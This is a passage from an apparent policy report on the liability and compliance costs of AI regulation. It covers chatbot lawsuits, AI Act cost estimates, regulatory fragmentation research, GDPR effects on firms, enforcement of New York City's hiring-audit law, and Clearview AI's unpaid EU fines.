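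The Federal Trade Commission is asking for similar material. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. The commission polices deceptive business practices, so it can compare a company's public statements with its staff's internal messages. In 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children.

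Plaintiffs in private suits over chatbots cite both the safety work that companies did and the work they allegedly skipped. Adam Raine's parents argue that OpenAI knew their son was in danger because its monitoring had flagged messages in his chats. Seven other suits, which families and users filed in California in November 2025, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing of its GPT-4o model into a week. Having no testing records would weaken the company's defense against that claim. In a Florida case over another teenager's death, a federal judge ruled in May 2025 that Character.AI's app could count as a product for claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury weighed the company's internal records.

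These suits suggest that avoiding knowledge of a product's risks protects a chatbot developer less than it protects a chemical manufacturer. The user's family can often read the chatbot's conversations, and lawyers can present a short test as carelessness. But the plaintiffs still have to win, and developers have to decide what to write down this year, before the verdicts.

### Protecting test results without hiding them

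Developers could ask lawmakers to keep safety tests out of court altogether, but on the figures for the insulin app, that would achieve little. If the law shielded a company from liability for whatever a good-faith fix had missed, the careful company's expected cost would fall from €100,000 to €80,000, but a rival that skipped the test would still pay nothing. The shield would benefit firms that would have tested anyway without giving the others a reason to start. Keeping all tests out of court would be worse, because a company could find the flaw, leave it in place and stop the injured patient from proving that it knew.

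The public also loses useful information. Patients who know an app is unreliable can check a dose, parents can keep a child off a chatbot, and regulators can warn other developers about the same fault. California's complaint depends on a number that only OpenAI could have supplied.

The better-supported approach combines a duty to test with lighter penalties for companies that promptly report and fix a problem, as the federal audit policy does. Regulators would see the results, and injured people could still claim compensation. The protection would apply mainly to fines and punitive damages, where a written warning does a careful company the most harm. The public would be worse off if a company reported a danger late but claimed to have reported it promptly, so someone would need to enforce the conditions.

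Some protection for candid analysis also seems reasonable, similar to the hospital law, so that staff could write frankly about why a failure happened while courts could still see the underlying facts. The line between fact and analysis is harder to draw for AI than for a hospital. A log of what the chatbot told a user is plainly factual, and a memo about what the engineers should have done is plainly analysis. A red-team report, in which testers describe how they made the model misbehave, contains both, and each side in a lawsuit would want it more than any other document.

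## What compliance costs, and how much of it comes from overlap

Safety records can expose a careful developer to lawsuits, and they cost money even when nobody sues. Estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act range from about €6,000 for one system to €400,000 for one small company. All of them are forecasts, because the high-risk duties for products like the CV screener don't start until December 2027. Almost all of them also treat the AI Act as the only law a company has to follow.

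### Where the familiar figures come from

Most of the figures go back to one study that the European Commission paid for. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, worked for the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. They used the standard cost model, which lists the tasks that a rule creates, estimates the hours each one takes and multiplies the hours by a wage. They could not observe a company complying, since the Act was still a proposal. For an average AI system worth €170,000, they priced five groups of requirements:

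| Requirement | Cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The estimated compliance cost is 17% of €170,000, or about €29,000, for one high-risk system whose developer does none of the required work already. *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*, a 2021 legal news item from DataGuidance, presented the figure as a share of "total AI investment costs", which wrongly suggests that it applies to the whole industry. The largest part of the cost is for robustness and accuracy. A company that sells CV software presumably does some of that testing already, so its added cost would probably be lower.

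The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) estimated much lower costs of €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify it. These figures exclude work that firms would do anyway, as well as human oversight, which the Commission estimated would cost the system's users a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

The six-figure estimates come from a different item, the quality management system, which is a company's written procedures for controlling design, testing, complaints and corrections. Renda and colleagues estimated that building one from scratch costs €193,000 to €330,000 and maintaining it costs €71,400 a year. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, warned that a small firm with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000, almost exactly the top set-up estimate plus one year's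 maintenance. Three of the study's authors replied that critics had applied the study's upper figures too widely, since they covered only high-risk systems and firms that did not already meet the requirements.

| Figure | What it pays for | One-off or recurring | Existing quality system |
|---|---|---|---|
| €6,000–7,000 | Requirements for one system, beyond normal practice | Per system | Cost left out |
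| €29,277, or 17% | All five requirements for one system | Per system; the Commission later counted part of it as annual | Cost left out |
| €71,400 | Maintaining a quality system | Annual | Already built |
| €193,000–330,000 | Building a quality system | One-off | None |
| €216,000–319,000 | First year for a firm of 50 with one product | Mostly one-off | None |
| Up to €400,000 | Building a quality system and running it for a year | Mostly one-off | None |

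For the CV company, which has a dozen employees, the €71,400 probably matters most because it recurs and is roughly one more salary. The July amendments may reduce it by letting small firms run a simplified quality system. A medical device maker already needs a quality system under its own sector's rules, so it avoids most of the set-up cost.

In the cost formula for combined laws, each of these sums is the cost of one law by itself, so none includes the cost of overlap. Renda and colleagues list legal costs and compatibility with existing conformity assessments among the challenges and limitations of their estimate, and a second law would change the cost in both areas.

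### How many developers would pay

In its 2021 assessment, the Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Industry groups have disputed that range ever since, because the total compliance cost to Europe depends on it.

For *AI Act Impact Survey*, Liebl and Klein (2022) asked 113 European start-ups to classify their own systems under the draft Act, and at least 33% of the systems looked high-risk. Both work for appliedAI, a Munich organisation that promotes the use of AI, and AI associations from countries including France, Germany and Sweden contributed to the survey. Start-ups worried about the Act had more reason to answer. Lawmakers later exempted systems in sensitive fields that do only minor or preparatory tasks, so some of the 33% would no longer count. When appliedAI did its own classification of 106 business uses of AI in 2023, it found that 18% were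 high-risk and could not tell whether another 40% were.

The largest attempt so far is the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), produced with funding from Bavaria's digital ministry. The researchers collected descriptions of 2,451 uses of AI from the websites of 628 German start-ups. A language model sorted the uses into the Act's risk categories, and lawyers reviewed the results. The researchers couldn't classify 69 of the start-ups, and they counted 142 of the other 559 (25.4%) as high-risk. They conclude that the Commission's range does not apply to German AI start-ups.

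The two percentages measure different things, however. The Commission estimated a share of applications, while the institute gave each start-up the rating of its riskiest use. The start-ups have about four uses each. If each of the 142 had a single high-risk use, about 6.5% of all uses would be high-risk, near the bottom of the Commission's range. If all their uses were high-risk, the share would be about 25%. The study is therefore consistent with the Commission's estimate for applications. The study is better evidence of how many firms will need a quality system, since a firm needs one even if only one of its products is high-risk.

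The 25.4% estimate has its own weaknesses, because marketing copy seldom describes a product precisely and the researchers did not consider the exemption for minor tasks. The true share affects the total cost to Europe but not the cost to the CV company, whose product is high-risk on any reading.

### What companies report

Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 AI providers about the technical standards that are supposed to explain how to comply. Smaller firms expected to pay about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, and their managers expected to spend 10% to 20% of their time on compliance. This cost is higher than the 2021 maintenance figure but of the same order of magnitude. The firms made these estimates before the standards were finished.

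*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) deals more directly with overlap. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported it. The study draws on 15 interviews with companies and civil society organisations, held in September and October 2025, and a workshop with 15 participants. Companies complained of redundant documentation and reporting, conflicting definitions across laws, and authorities that don't coordinate. Most participants still supported the Act's aims, and the civil society groups warned against using simplification to weaken the Act.

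Hacker and colleagues report high compliance costs as a theme of their fifteen interviews, but they don't estimate how much of those costs comes from duplication. The interviews can show that a problem exists and what it looks like, but not how common it is, particularly since the researchers chose participants for their variety.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) gives rough evidence of how common different compliance difficulties are. In a consultation of small and medium-sized firms that drew 106 responses, 30% named uncertainty about the AI Act's scope and rules as a difficulty, while only 8% named bureaucratic hurdles or duplication with existing requirements. In a separate survey of 44 companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early, 75% complained of ambiguous rules or missing guidance, and 57% expected problems from responsibilities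 being divided among authorities.

The 8% may understate the problem, because most of the small firms consulted didn't know the laws in detail, and a firm notices that two assessments repeat each other when it writes the second. The early volunteers are more like careful developers, but nearly half had more than 750 employees.

### The Commission's €5 billion

When the Commission proposed its package of digital amendments in November 2025, it claimed savings for business of up to €5 billion by 2029. The working document arrives at this by taking €1.336 billion a year for three years and adding €1.044 billion in one-off savings. Nearly all of the one-off sum comes from sparing providers of custom-made cloud services the cost of renegotiating contracts. The annual savings break down as follows:

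| Change | Annual saving for business, upper estimate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer cookie banners | €820 million | 61% |
| AI Act amendments | €429 million | 32% |
| One portal for cybersecurity incident reports | €42 million | 3% |
| Other data rules | €45 million | 3% |

About half of the AI Act saving, €223 million, comes from no longer requiring companies to train their staff in AI. The Commission assumed that this duty cost each of the roughly 223,000 larger EU enterprises that use AI an average of €1,000 a year. Most of these enterprises use AI but don't develop it.

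The other large item, €68 million to €204 million, comes from delaying the high-risk duties until companies have technical standards to follow. In the survey of volunteers, 20% of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80% without standards, 13% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, and 27% a rise of 20% to 50%. The other 40% gave no figure. The Commission derived an average increase of 34% and applied it to its 2021 estimate of total costs. Weighting the midpoint of each range (80% for the top group) by its share of respondents gives exactly 34%, but only if the companies that gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. The percentages fit only 15 or 30 respondents, so the average is based on guesses from 9 or 18 companies.

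The Commission counts this saving in each of the three years. By 2029 the high-risk duties will apply with or without the delay, so the delay seems unlikely to save anyone money then.

The only clear estimate of what overlap costs comes from the Commission's figures for a single incident-reporting portal. The Commission assumed that 160,000 organisations each have 1.18 incidents a year, that reporting one takes 12 hours of staff time worth €440, and that the portal would halve the work, saving €41.5 million a year. The same document also estimates the saving at about €295,000 a year, based on the 1,340 incidents that reached the EU's cybersecurity database in 2024. The larger figure assumes that companies report every incident, which they currently don't. Neither estimate includes reports under the AI Act.

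The Commission acknowledges that it has "no reliable evidence or estimate of compliance cost" for its other AI Act measures. The €5 billion may be a fair guess at what the whole package is worth to business, but AI accounts for only about a quarter of it, and very little of that quarter comes from making the AI Act fit with other laws.

### A study that isolates overlap

The best measurement of overlap comes from American finance research, not AI research. *Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2025) studies what happens to companies when several federal agencies regulate the same subject. It uses the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of proposed rules, final rules and notices.

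A program sorted the text published from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics, such as endangered species or health insurance, by finding words that tend to occur together. The researchers then worked out each agency's share of the words on each topic. If $\omega_{i,a}$ is agency $a$'s share of topic $i$, the topic's fragmentation is

$$F_i = 1 - \sum_a \omega_{i,a}^2$$

The score is 0 if one agency writes everything, 0.095 if one writes 95% of the words and another writes 5%, and 0.5 if two agencies write half each.

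Next, the researchers ran the same program on companies' annual reports, to find how much each company's business concerns each topic. A company's exposure is the average of the topic scores, weighted by $P_{f,i}$, the share of company $f$'s report that deals with topic $i$:

$$F_f = \sum_i P_{f,i} F_i$$

A bank gets a high score if it writes mostly about subjects that many agencies regulate. The researchers checked the scores against the Federal Register and found that more agencies name high-scoring companies there than low-scoring ones.

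The final sample has 60,573 company-years. Kalmenovitz and colleagues compare each company with itself over time and with others in its industry in the same year, so a bad year for all banks doesn't distort the result. They also hold constant the amount of regulation on a company's topics and the number of topics it deals with, to separate the effect of having several regulators from the effect of having many rules. In a placebo test, they match companies to topics at random 1,000 times to confirm that the method itself didn't produce the pattern.

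The effect sizes below come from the working-paper version, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022). Each is the change in the year after fragmentation rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the sample.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Overhead costs as a share of assets | Up by 3.8% of a standard deviation |
| Productivity | Down by 3.2% of a standard deviation |
| Return on assets | Down by 4.7% to 5.0% of a standard deviation |
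| Growth in assets | 5.7% slower |
| Companies leaving the industry | 8.6% more |

The overhead figure works out to about one percentage point of assets, or roughly $1 million a year for a company with $100 million in assets. Employment also rises with fragmentation, which is consistent with companies hiring people to deal with the extra regulators. The published version also reports that small companies become more likely to leave their industry.

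The main reason for doubt is that companies do not receive regulators at random. Fragmentation rose sharply between 2008 and 2010, when agencies rushed to respond to the financial crisis. Banks with the worst mortgages may have both attracted more agencies and lost more money, and comparing them with other banks would not remove that problem. The researchers control for profitability and investment prospects, which helps. They also wanted to test what happened around sudden changes in fragmentation, but the data had too few suitable cases.

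*The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets* studies the price of companies rather than their compliance costs, but it treats fragmentation as a burden that buyers accept only when a deal makes strong strategic sense. It uses Donald Trump's election in 2016, after which fragmentation fell sharply, as an outside shock.

### Inconsistent rules and repeated ones

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also asked whether the cost comes from redundant or inconsistent requirements. If two agencies both require a factory to report its pollution, the requirements are redundant. They are also inconsistent if one agency wants metric units and the other imperial, because someone then has to convert the numbers.

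The researchers reasoned that agencies are unlikely to contradict each other in a document they write together. About 80% of Federal Register documents are written by a single agency. If inconsistency matters, fragmentation should hurt a company less when it deals mostly with topics on which agencies write jointly. The researchers found this pattern for nearly every outcome, and they conclude that inconsistency hurts companies more than redundancy does.

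The working paper's estimates are stronger evidence that coordination between agencies helps than that inconsistency accounts for most of the cost. The estimated effect on overhead is 0.545 in general and 0.432 for companies that deal mostly with jointly written topics. Joint writing is therefore associated with a reduction of about a fifth, which leaves four-fifths to other causes, including redundancy. Inconsistency's share may be more than a fifth, because agencies can contradict each other even in joint documents.

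### How far this applies to AI law

The study supports the plausible claim that AI developers' costs rise when several regulators cover one subject, even if the amount of regulation stays the same. The average company in the sample spent more on reconciling requirements than it saved by reusing work. The size of the effect is much harder to apply to AI developers.

The sample consists of companies listed on American stock exchanges, so it includes nothing like a private firm with a dozen employees. It also covers only federal agencies, which leaves out the state laws, private lawsuits and foreign regulators that cause most of the CV company's difficulties.

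The index also counts agencies, but overlap in AI law is often between statutes. Colorado's attorney general writes the rules under both the state's Privacy Act and its new AI law. An index like this one would count the two laws as unfragmented, although a Denver employer can't tell whether a single notice satisfies both. Similarly, the conflict between the AI Act and the GDPR over bias testing in Germany would remain even if one authority enforced both.

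The finding on coordination seems the safest to apply to the EU. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board are preparing joint guidance on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together, which is roughly what the researchers mean by a jointly written document. If the American pattern holds in the EU, the guidance should reduce the cost of overlap, but most of that cost will remain.

### What nobody has measured

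No study has measured how much the combination of laws adds to an AI developer's costs. To measure this for the CV company, a researcher would need to know how many hours it spends on the GDPR, the AI Act and its other duties together, and how many hours each would take if it were the only one that applied. Companies don't keep their accounts that way. An hour with a lawyer on whether Colorado requires one notice or two is recorded as legal fees, and the time an engineer spends rewriting a test report for a second authority is recorded as ordinary work.

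It is uncertain whether overlap raises or lowers compliance costs. A company that already follows the GDPR may save work on its first assessment under the AI Act and lose the saving later, as in the German city example, where the hours are invented. Nobody will be able to check this for high-risk hiring software until companies have been subject to both laws for a year or two.

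## Whether firms that comply pay more than firms that do not

An average cost of overlap, even if someone measured it, could hide large differences between firms. Critics of AI regulation give two explanations for an uneven burden and often conflate them. The first is that much compliance work is the same for small and large firms, so it takes a larger share of a small firm's income. The second is that if regulators seldom catch violators, only the firms that obey the law bear its costs. Weak enforcement can therefore put a compliant firm with 5,000 employees at a disadvantage to a noncompliant firm with a dozen.

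### The arithmetic of size and of obedience

Suppose that complying with a law costs €200,000 whatever the size of the firm. That is 10% of revenue for a firm that earns €2 million a year and 0.01% for one that earns €2 billion. The small firm may have to raise its price or drop the product, while the cost will have little effect on the large firm.

Suppose a duty costs €250,000 to meet, and a firm that ignores it has a 2% chance of a €5 million fine. Ignoring the duty then costs €100,000 on average, €150,000 less than complying. Complying becomes cheaper if the chance of a fine rises above 5% or the fine rises above €12.5 million.

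For a firm as small as the CV company, the AI Act's fines give even less reason to comply. The usual cap on a small firm's fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower, so at €2 million in revenue the maximum is €60,000. Even a firm certain to receive that fine would pay less than the €250,000 that the duty costs. The authority's power to order the screener off the market is a much bigger threat to the company.

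The two problems need different remedies. Exempting small firms from part of a duty lowers the 10% but does not help a large, careful firm whose rival ignores the rule. More inspections would help careful firms of every size, but small ones would still pay the 10%.

### Firm size and the GDPR

The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from the GDPR, which regulators have enforced since May 2018. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses a global cloud provider's monthly records of the data stored and computing bought by tens of thousands of firms between 2015 and 2021. It compares EU firms with similar American firms in the same industries. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than the comparison with American firms implied.

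To turn this into a cost, they modelled how firms combine data and computing. If a firm stores less data than prices alone would predict, it is behaving as though data had become more expensive. On average, EU firms behaved as though the GDPR had made data 22% more expensive. The increase was 28.6% for the smallest fifth of firms and about 14% for the largest fifth. Because firms spend far more on computing than on data, and more again on staff and equipment, the effect on total costs was small:

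| Industry | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in the cost of data and computing together | Rise in total production costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 5.3% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 3.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 2.5% | 0.08% |

Small firms are at a real disadvantage, but the expense involved is minor. It also differs from the fixed cost in the example above, because Demirer and colleagues estimate only costs that vary with production. A data protection officer's salary does not depend on how many gigabytes the firm stores, so their estimate probably leaves out most of it. Surveys they cite put the total cost of GDPR compliance between $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. By these figures, compliance costs large firms more, but it could still take up a smaller share of their revenue.

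The estimated increase in the cost of data ranges from almost nothing for some firms to a doubling for others. Some of that spread is noise, and some reflects how much personal data a firm handles. Some may also reflect differences in compliance, because a firm that ignored the GDPR would have no reason to change how much data it stored. In the cloud records, that firm would look the same as one with little personal data to protect.

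Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, studied the profits of 276,638 firms with patents in 31 countries from 2011 to 2020. They calculated how much of each industry's output in each country went to EU consumers, then checked whether the more exposed industries did worse once the GDPR applied. For technology firms, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a 2.1% fall in profits and no change in sales. One-off expenses and wage bills rose, which suggests that profits fell because of compliance spending and not lost customers. The effect on profits was no longer statistically significant from 2019. An earlier version, *The GDPR effect*, reported an 8% fall in profits across all the firms studied, but the 2024 article finds no significant effect on that broader group.

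Frey and Presidente, whose work the bank Citi funded, got different results for small and large firms depending on how they measured size. When they used number of employees, the effect was about two percentage points worse for small firms than for large ones. When they used total assets, only small firms lost significantly, and when they used sales, there was no difference. They urge caution because their database contains too few small firms.

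The estimated average loss of 2.1% is based on each industry's exposure to the GDPR, not each firm's, so a Canadian software company that spent heavily on compliance counts the same as one that ignored the law. Nobody knows what proportion of firms ignored it, but if half did so at no cost, the other half would have lost about 4.2% on average.

Large suppliers may also gain from a rule that burdens everyone. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied the outside companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Its published version covers more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites cut their use of such suppliers by 15% for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, mostly among suppliers that use personal data. Frey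 and Presidente describe the effects as short-lived. The data would not show whether small suppliers with excellent privacy practices lost customers to large ones with worse practices.

### New York City's hiring-audit law

Evidence about compliance has to come from a law under which outsiders can check who complies. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, comes close. An employer that uses software to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on its website and notify candidates. The audit calculates the same kind of ratio as the screener's 0.70, by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a violation lasting all year could cost at most $547,500.

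For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers in the autumn of 2023 and search the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had posted both.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some employers use no such software, and others may notify candidates only after they apply, and the students did not apply. Employers also decide for themselves whether their software counts. Under the city's rules, it counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule a human conclusion. Of two employers using the same CV screener, one might therefore need an audit and the other might not. Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and one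 had stopped using its tools for jobs in the city. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

Interviews with people in the audit industry for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) suggest that confusion about the law is not the only reason employers fail to post audits. According to Wright and colleagues' account of those interviews, several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of software that the law covered and then declined to post the results. Some interviewees also believed that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths guideline. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios that employers published were below 0.80. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups before the students began searching.

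Overlapping laws are a plausible reason for this. A posted audit gives rejected applicants the same kind of evidence as the CV company's internal tests, and they don't need a subpoena to get it. No federal rule protects employers that publish because a city told them to. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise clients that breaking the city's law is less risky than supplying the evidence. If so, the two laws together create a burden that falls only on employers who obey both. But the evidence is circumstantial, because employers with good results also have more reason to publish.

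New York State's comptroller then examined how the city enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the December 2025 findings, which cover the law's first two years. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, and 75% never reached the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

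According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city chose the 32 companies it reviewed from academic and civil-liberties research that listed employers with published audits. Employers that had posted nothing could not be selected, so the scrutiny fell on those that had at least tried to comply.

Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, also report that the agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Rejected applicants can hardly complain about software they were never told about, so an employer that doesn't disclose its software still faces little risk of enforcement.

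That may be changing. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the agency has a larger budget, more staff and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities. More public audits would suggest that the pressure is working. Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 audit reports by November 2024, some 16 months after the law took effect.

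### Clearview's fines and OpenAI's changes

A regulator can catch a firm, fine it and still not be able to make it pay. Clearview AI, a company in New York, copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet to build a search engine for identifying people. According to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*, campaigners complained to five European data protection authorities in 2021, and all five ruled against the company. The Dutch authority later fined it as well. The fines in euros add up to €95.7 million:

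| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for ignoring the earlier order | 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* adds that the Dutch authority also imposed four orders, with further penalties for disobeying them. Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024) reported that Clearview's chief legal officer called the decision "unenforceable". Italy had not managed to enforce its own fine by 2025, when Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reported that the company had neither paid nor deleted Italians' data, and that an Italian commissioner was asking the US Federal Trade Commission for help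 in formally notifying it. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation of the Greek fine, describes similar enforcement problems across Europe.

The expected cost of breaking the law therefore depends on a third factor, the chance that the regulator can collect the fine. A firm that is certain to be fined €5 million but has only a 2% chance of having to pay faces the same expected cost as the firm in the earlier example, which regulators would probably never notice.

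OpenAI responded very differently when the Italian authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023, as Compliance Week reported at the time. The company withdrew the service and restored it about four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a form for objecting to the use of one's data in training. The authority fined it €15 million anyway in December 2024. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period and contested it. Meta likewise paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts when the Irish regulator asked it to in 2024, which delayed the plan by about a year.

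On this evidence, the firms that answered regulators paid more than the firm that didn't, but they also had more to protect. OpenAI wanted Italian subscribers and Meta has offices and hundreds of millions of users in the EU, whereas Clearview sells mainly to American police forces. Clearview did lose something, because the Dutch authority warned Dutch organisations that they would also break the law by using its service. The comparison shows that a law burdens firms with customers or property within the regulator's reach, whether or not those firms are careful.

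### Who signed the EU's code of practice

Model makers choose publicly whether to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to makers of the most advanced models. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models bind every maker that supplies them in the EU, and one that doesn't sign the code must show compliance in some other way.

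The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025, since updated) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and much smaller firms such as Pleias and LINAGORA. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and, according to TechInformed, accused the rest of the code of "overreach". No Chinese developer is on the list.

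Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties for model developers" and of measures that go well beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). The second complaint is a version of the claim that careful firms pay more, because only firms that sign take on whatever the code adds to the law.

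The Commission offers companies that sign the EU code of practice less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The smaller fines were worth nothing in the first year, because the Commission could not fine model makers under these rules until August 2026. A company that refused to sign could spend that year watching what signatories had to do.

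Signing the code is also a poor measure of how careful a firm is. Meta cooperated with the Irish privacy regulator but rejected the code, and another firm might sign for the publicity and do little else. Several small firms did sign, though, which is some evidence against the idea that only giants can afford to.

### Preparing early for rules that change

Careful developers start work before a deadline, but deadlines for AI rules have been unreliable. The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but in July lawmakers postponed them to December 2027. If the CV company had its quality management system ready on time, it would spend about €95,000 maintaining the system during those 16 months, when no law required it, based on the Commission's 2021 study, which estimated upkeep at €71,400 a year. A rival that had done nothing could rely on the exemption for products already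 on the market and might never have to build such a system.

Colorado lawmakers repealed the 2024 act about six weeks before it was due to take effect. A firm that had prepared for it can reuse its disclosures, but its risk management programme and impact assessments are now useful mainly for avoiding or defending against a discrimination claim.

A hypothetical example shows how this rewards waiting. Preparing early costs €250,000, and preparing at the last minute costs €300,000. If there is a 40% chance that lawmakers repeal the rule first, a firm that waits expects to pay 60% of €300,000, or €180,000. At these prices, waiting is cheaper on average whenever the chance of repeal is more than one in six. Waiting until a rule applies is lawful, so a regulator would not consider the firm careless for doing it.

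Preparing early for a law is less wasteful when the law takes effect on schedule. Frey and Presidente found that profits were already falling in 2017, the year before the GDPR was enforced, probably because firms were spending on compliance in advance. Enforcement began on schedule, so the spending served its purpose. New York City, by contrast, postponed its audit law twice before it took effect, and each delay gives firms another reason to doubt the next deadline.

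### What compliance can earn, and what breaking the law can cost

Customers may reward careful firms. Shortly after New York's law took effect, Wright and colleagues collected 19 audit reports, five of them from software vendors, which the law does not cover. The vendors presumably published because employers wanted to see an audit before buying. A German employer choosing between two CV screeners in 2028 will have a similar reason to prefer the one with a CE mark, since the employer has its own duties as a deployer. Buyers have less reason to prefer careful firms where enforcement is weak, because the buyers face less risk themselves. They also need to be able to tell which firms are careful, and the websites that kept their largest suppliers after the GDPR may have used size as a substitute for care.

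Fines can be much larger than the €60,000 that a tiny firm faces. Frey and Presidente list GDPR fines of €50 million for Google and €35 million for H&M, but such fines are unusual. Clearview's second French penalty, at €5.2 million, ranks 65th of the 3,059 fines recorded on GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Clearview AI* page. About 2% of recorded fines are that large, so the €5 million in the earlier example is more than regulators usually impose. The 2% is a share of fines and doesn't measure a firm's chance of receiving one. An order to stop can hurt more than a fine, as OpenAI's four weeks without Italian users suggest, and private lawsuits add to the risk.

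The hardest objection to answer is that almost none of this research measures how careful a firm is. The GDPR studies record a firm's size, industry and location. The cloud data moderately support the claim that the GDPR weighed more on small firms, and the profit data weakly support it, but neither can show whether careful firms paid more than careless ones of the same size. The New York research records which employers complied by posting audits, but not what complying cost them. Those employers may have been the ones whose software passed comfortably, so complying cost them little. The employers for whom it would have been expensive are probably among those that posted nothing, and no one outside those companies knows what their audits would have cost.

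## Whether users and developers move to less careful suppliers

A firm that pays more to comply may raise its price, drop features or leave a market. Some of its customers will then do without the product, and others will go to a supplier that ignores the rule. Those who switch may suffer more harm than they would have without the rule.

### When diversion cancels a rule's benefit

Suppose 100,000 people use a type of AI product that harms two in every thousand of them each year, or 200 people. A new rule halves that rate at suppliers that comply. Suppliers that ignore it harm ten in every thousand. If nobody switches to those suppliers, harms fall from 200 to 100. If 10% of users switch, the 90,000 who stay suffer 90 harms and the 10,000 who leave suffer 100, so the total falls only to 190. If about 11% switch, the total is back to 200.

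The break-even share of users, $d^*$, is

$$d^* = \frac{h_0 - h_1}{h_2 - h_1}$$

where $h_0$ is the rate of harm before the rule, $h_1$ the rate at complying suppliers afterwards, and $h_2$ the rate at suppliers that ignore the rule. In the example it is (2 − 1) / (10 − 1), or one in nine. The result depends heavily on $h_2$:

| Harms per thousand users at careless suppliers | Share of users who must switch to cancel the benefit |
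|---|---|
| 2 (no worse than before the rule) | 100% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 5% |

If less careful suppliers have no higher a harm rate than all suppliers had before the rule, people switching to them can shrink the rule's benefit but never reverse it. The harm rate at those suppliers matters as much as the number of people who switch, which is what critics who warn about diversion usually discuss. The harm rate is also harder to find out, because careless suppliers seldom count the people they harm.

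### Age checks on pornography sites

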